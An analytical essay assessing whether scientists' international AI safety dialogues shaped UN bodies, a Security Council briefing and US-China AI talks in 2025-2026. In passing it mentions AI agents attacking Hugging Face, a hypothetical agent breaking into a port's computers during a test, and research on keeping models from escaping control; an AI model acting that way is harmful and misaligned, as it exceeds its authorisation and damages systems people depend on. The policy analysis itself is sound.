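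The ITU's 2025 report cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements in a footnote, which shows only that somebody at the agency knew about them. Any larger effect probably came through private conversations, which leave as little evidence as the staff meetings in Congress.

Several people were involved in both the dialogues and the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton as a signatory of two. Both were senior advisers to the Report, as were Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, another Tsinghua scientist who took part at Ditchley Park. Because of this overlap, agreement between the Report and the dialogues is not independent confirmation.

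Organisers can reply that they want to find out what prominent people in both countries are willing to sign, not to run an opinion poll. Yao is useful to them because Chinese officials are likely to listen to him, whether or not he is typical of Chinese computer scientists. This is a good defence of the guest list, but it does not justify presenting the result as the consensus of scientists in general. The word "consensus" in the titles of the Beijing and Venice statements makes it easy to misread them that way.

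### Conferences where officials are present

In 2025 Singapore's government brought researchers and policymakers together to agree on what AI safety research should try to solve. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities as the shared view of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The Consensus builds on the first International AI Safety Report and divides the research into making systems trustworthy, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

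Rivals can agree on research priorities more easily than on rules. Neither the United States nor China loses anything if the other's models are less likely to escape control, whereas a limit on training could cause one of them to lose its lead. But the Consensus had no budget. It would have had influence if a government or company then funded research it had not already planned to support, and the document alone doesn't show whether any did.

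The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the summit there. Hinton and Bengio attended, as did researchers better known for studying present harms, such as Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, which made the guest list broader than at most safety meetings. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also came. At the end the association published ten requests to legislators and others, including ones for binding safety standards and more public money for research.

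The requests came too late for the summit because EU governments had finished endorsing the Paris statement the evening before the conference ended. The association may have cared more about later laws, in which case the timing matters less.

China's government supports a much larger event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, ran a forum on safety and governance at the 2025 conference. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes how the conference also became a place for workshops and policy dialogues, with senior people from industry, universities and government in one city. In 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the keynote, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

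The conference gives foreign researchers a rare chance to talk to people close to the Chinese government, but the host decides its outcomes. The chair's statement of 2026 called for more cooperation and highlighted open-source development, data security and risk (MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026)). Open-source development is a Chinese commercial priority as well as a way to share technology, and some safety researchers consider it a risk. Scientists who attend may lend prestige to a programme they did not choose.

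### The call for red lines and what the UN created

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people published a call for international red lines on AI. Hinton, Bengio and several Nobel laureates signed it, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it to the Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to enforce the agreement.

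The General Assembly had created two bodies for AI the month before the call, so the signatories can't take credit for them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss it. Neither body can prohibit anything, so both fall well short of what the signatories wanted.

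Other researchers tried to influence the panel while diplomats were still drafting the resolution. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel publish its annual report in time for the Dialogue. But the diplomats' first draft had already asked the panel to present its findings there, so this advice mostly refined an existing plan. The Oxford researchers also proposed a council of governments that could rewrite passages of the report by a two-thirds majority. This idea was more distinctive, so its adoption would have been strong evidence of their influence, but the Assembly created a panel of individual experts without such a council.

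The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that six months of consultations had produced over 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI. The number of submissions is therefore a poor measure of influence, since governments are the one group with the power to act. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

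Some advisers think the process could still produce firmer results. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results over an expected two sessions, beginning with a shared framework for evaluating frontier AI. Such a framework would help governments recognise a dangerous system but would not stop a company from building one.

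Critics have also questioned the scientific panel's independence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel should publish each member's financial and professional interests. It notes that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while at the IPCC a committee reviews declarations in confidence. The panel's only power is its credibility, so it has good reason to follow the stricter European practice, especially since many leading AI researchers have worked for or taken money from the companies they assess.

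### Whether red lines could be enforced

Red lines are only requests unless someone enforces them. The Stimson Center, a think tank, adds that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of telegrams, and that technology now changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus. The red-lines campaign's results so far support this view. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. By early December, weeks before the signatories' deadline, governments had reached no agreement on red lines.

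*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, from the scientists' dialogues, proposes a partial solution in which countries could bar developers that don't meet shared safety standards from selling their products. Each country would police its own market, so no world government would be needed.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the countries that join. It would accept a $100 million safety audit to keep that income. It would be less likely to give up a prohibited model if it expected to earn $15 billion from that model elsewhere. The method therefore works better for audits than for bans, and it works poorly unless the largest markets take part. American and Chinese developers have very large home markets, and their governments would have to impose the rule on their own companies. Market access also gives little control over a model used only inside a company. The July 2026 attack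 on Hugging Face began with such a model.

Statements without enforcement may still help bring about enforceable rules. If officials need to define unacceptable AI quickly after an accident, they are more likely to use a definition that experts from several countries have already accepted. This is a reasonable hope, but it makes the statements' influence almost impossible to disprove, because supporters can always say that an accident of the kind that would prompt officials to act has not happened yet.

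### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. The Council had discussed AI every year since 2023. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two scientists, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, as the planned outside speakers for September 2025. The company heads attracted far more press coverage than the scientists.

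Amodei proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He asked for common standards for testing models and ways for countries to check that others are keeping their promises. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he also wanted countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Altman said that governments accountable to their people, not laboratories in San Francisco, should make the most important decisions.

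Several of Amodei's ideas resemble the Venice statement, which called for emergency planning, independent audits and research on verification two years earlier. The resemblance is consistent with influence but doesn't establish it. Amodei's company has written its own testing policy since 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face would have suggested incident notification to almost anyone. None of the reports of his speech mentions the scientists' dialogues. Establishing a connection would require a draft of the speech that cited the Venice statement, or an account from one of his advisers.

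The link is firmer in Bengio's case, because he addressed the Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, which was set up to represent scientific evidence. He spent part of his speech disputing a claim the companies often make, saying that governments "should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race" because the race results from the companies' own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again.

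Delangue disagreed with the tone of the whole debate, arguing that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions and that the biggest danger is powerful AI in too few hands, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, which supports part of his argument. Because he took part, the Council heard more than one side, which it might not have at a meeting of safety researchers.

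The speakers had access to the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body, which can impose binding obligations on every country. But Council members disagreed over what to do, and any of the five permanent members can veto such obligations. Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, so an American veto of any ambitious measure would not have been surprising.

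### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China made more progress with each other than the Council did. In late September Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a separate channel to warn each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

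The two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI four months earlier, in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that they wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions the hacking risk from Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for concern. On the weekend before the September summit, officials discussed AI during trade negotiations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The talks thus grew out of economic diplomacy under the Treasury rather than out of the safety institutes and universities where most AI safety researchers have their contacts.

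In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that for the warning channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for warning each other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese port's computers during a test, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company reported the break-in, and Congress had not yet passed a law requiring it to do so. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow, even if the state passed the report on at once. The channel's usefulness may therefore depend on the same reporting rules that safety groups have been seeking in Congress.

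On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

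Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the closest the two governments have come to a red line. It is narrower than the red lines the scientists proposed because it concerns how armies use AI, not what developers may build. Neither side has described a way to verify it.

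Scientists had been asking for several of these things since 2023. Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI must always remain "under human control" resembles the language of their documents, but China's government had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, released in the same week as the first dialogue. Xi and President Biden had also agreed in 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials were therefore using the phrase before most of the scientists' statements appeared.

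The reports and official accounts of the 2026 talks do not mention the scientists' dialogues either. Mythos and the summer's attacks by AI agents explain the timing better, because they suddenly gave both governments a concrete danger in common. The dialogues may still have made agreement easier by showing officials in each country that experts in the other shared their fears. Briefing notes written by participants for either delegation would support the idea that the dialogues helped, as would the appointment of some of the same scientists to the official talks, which will need people who can judge whether an AI incident is serious enough to report.
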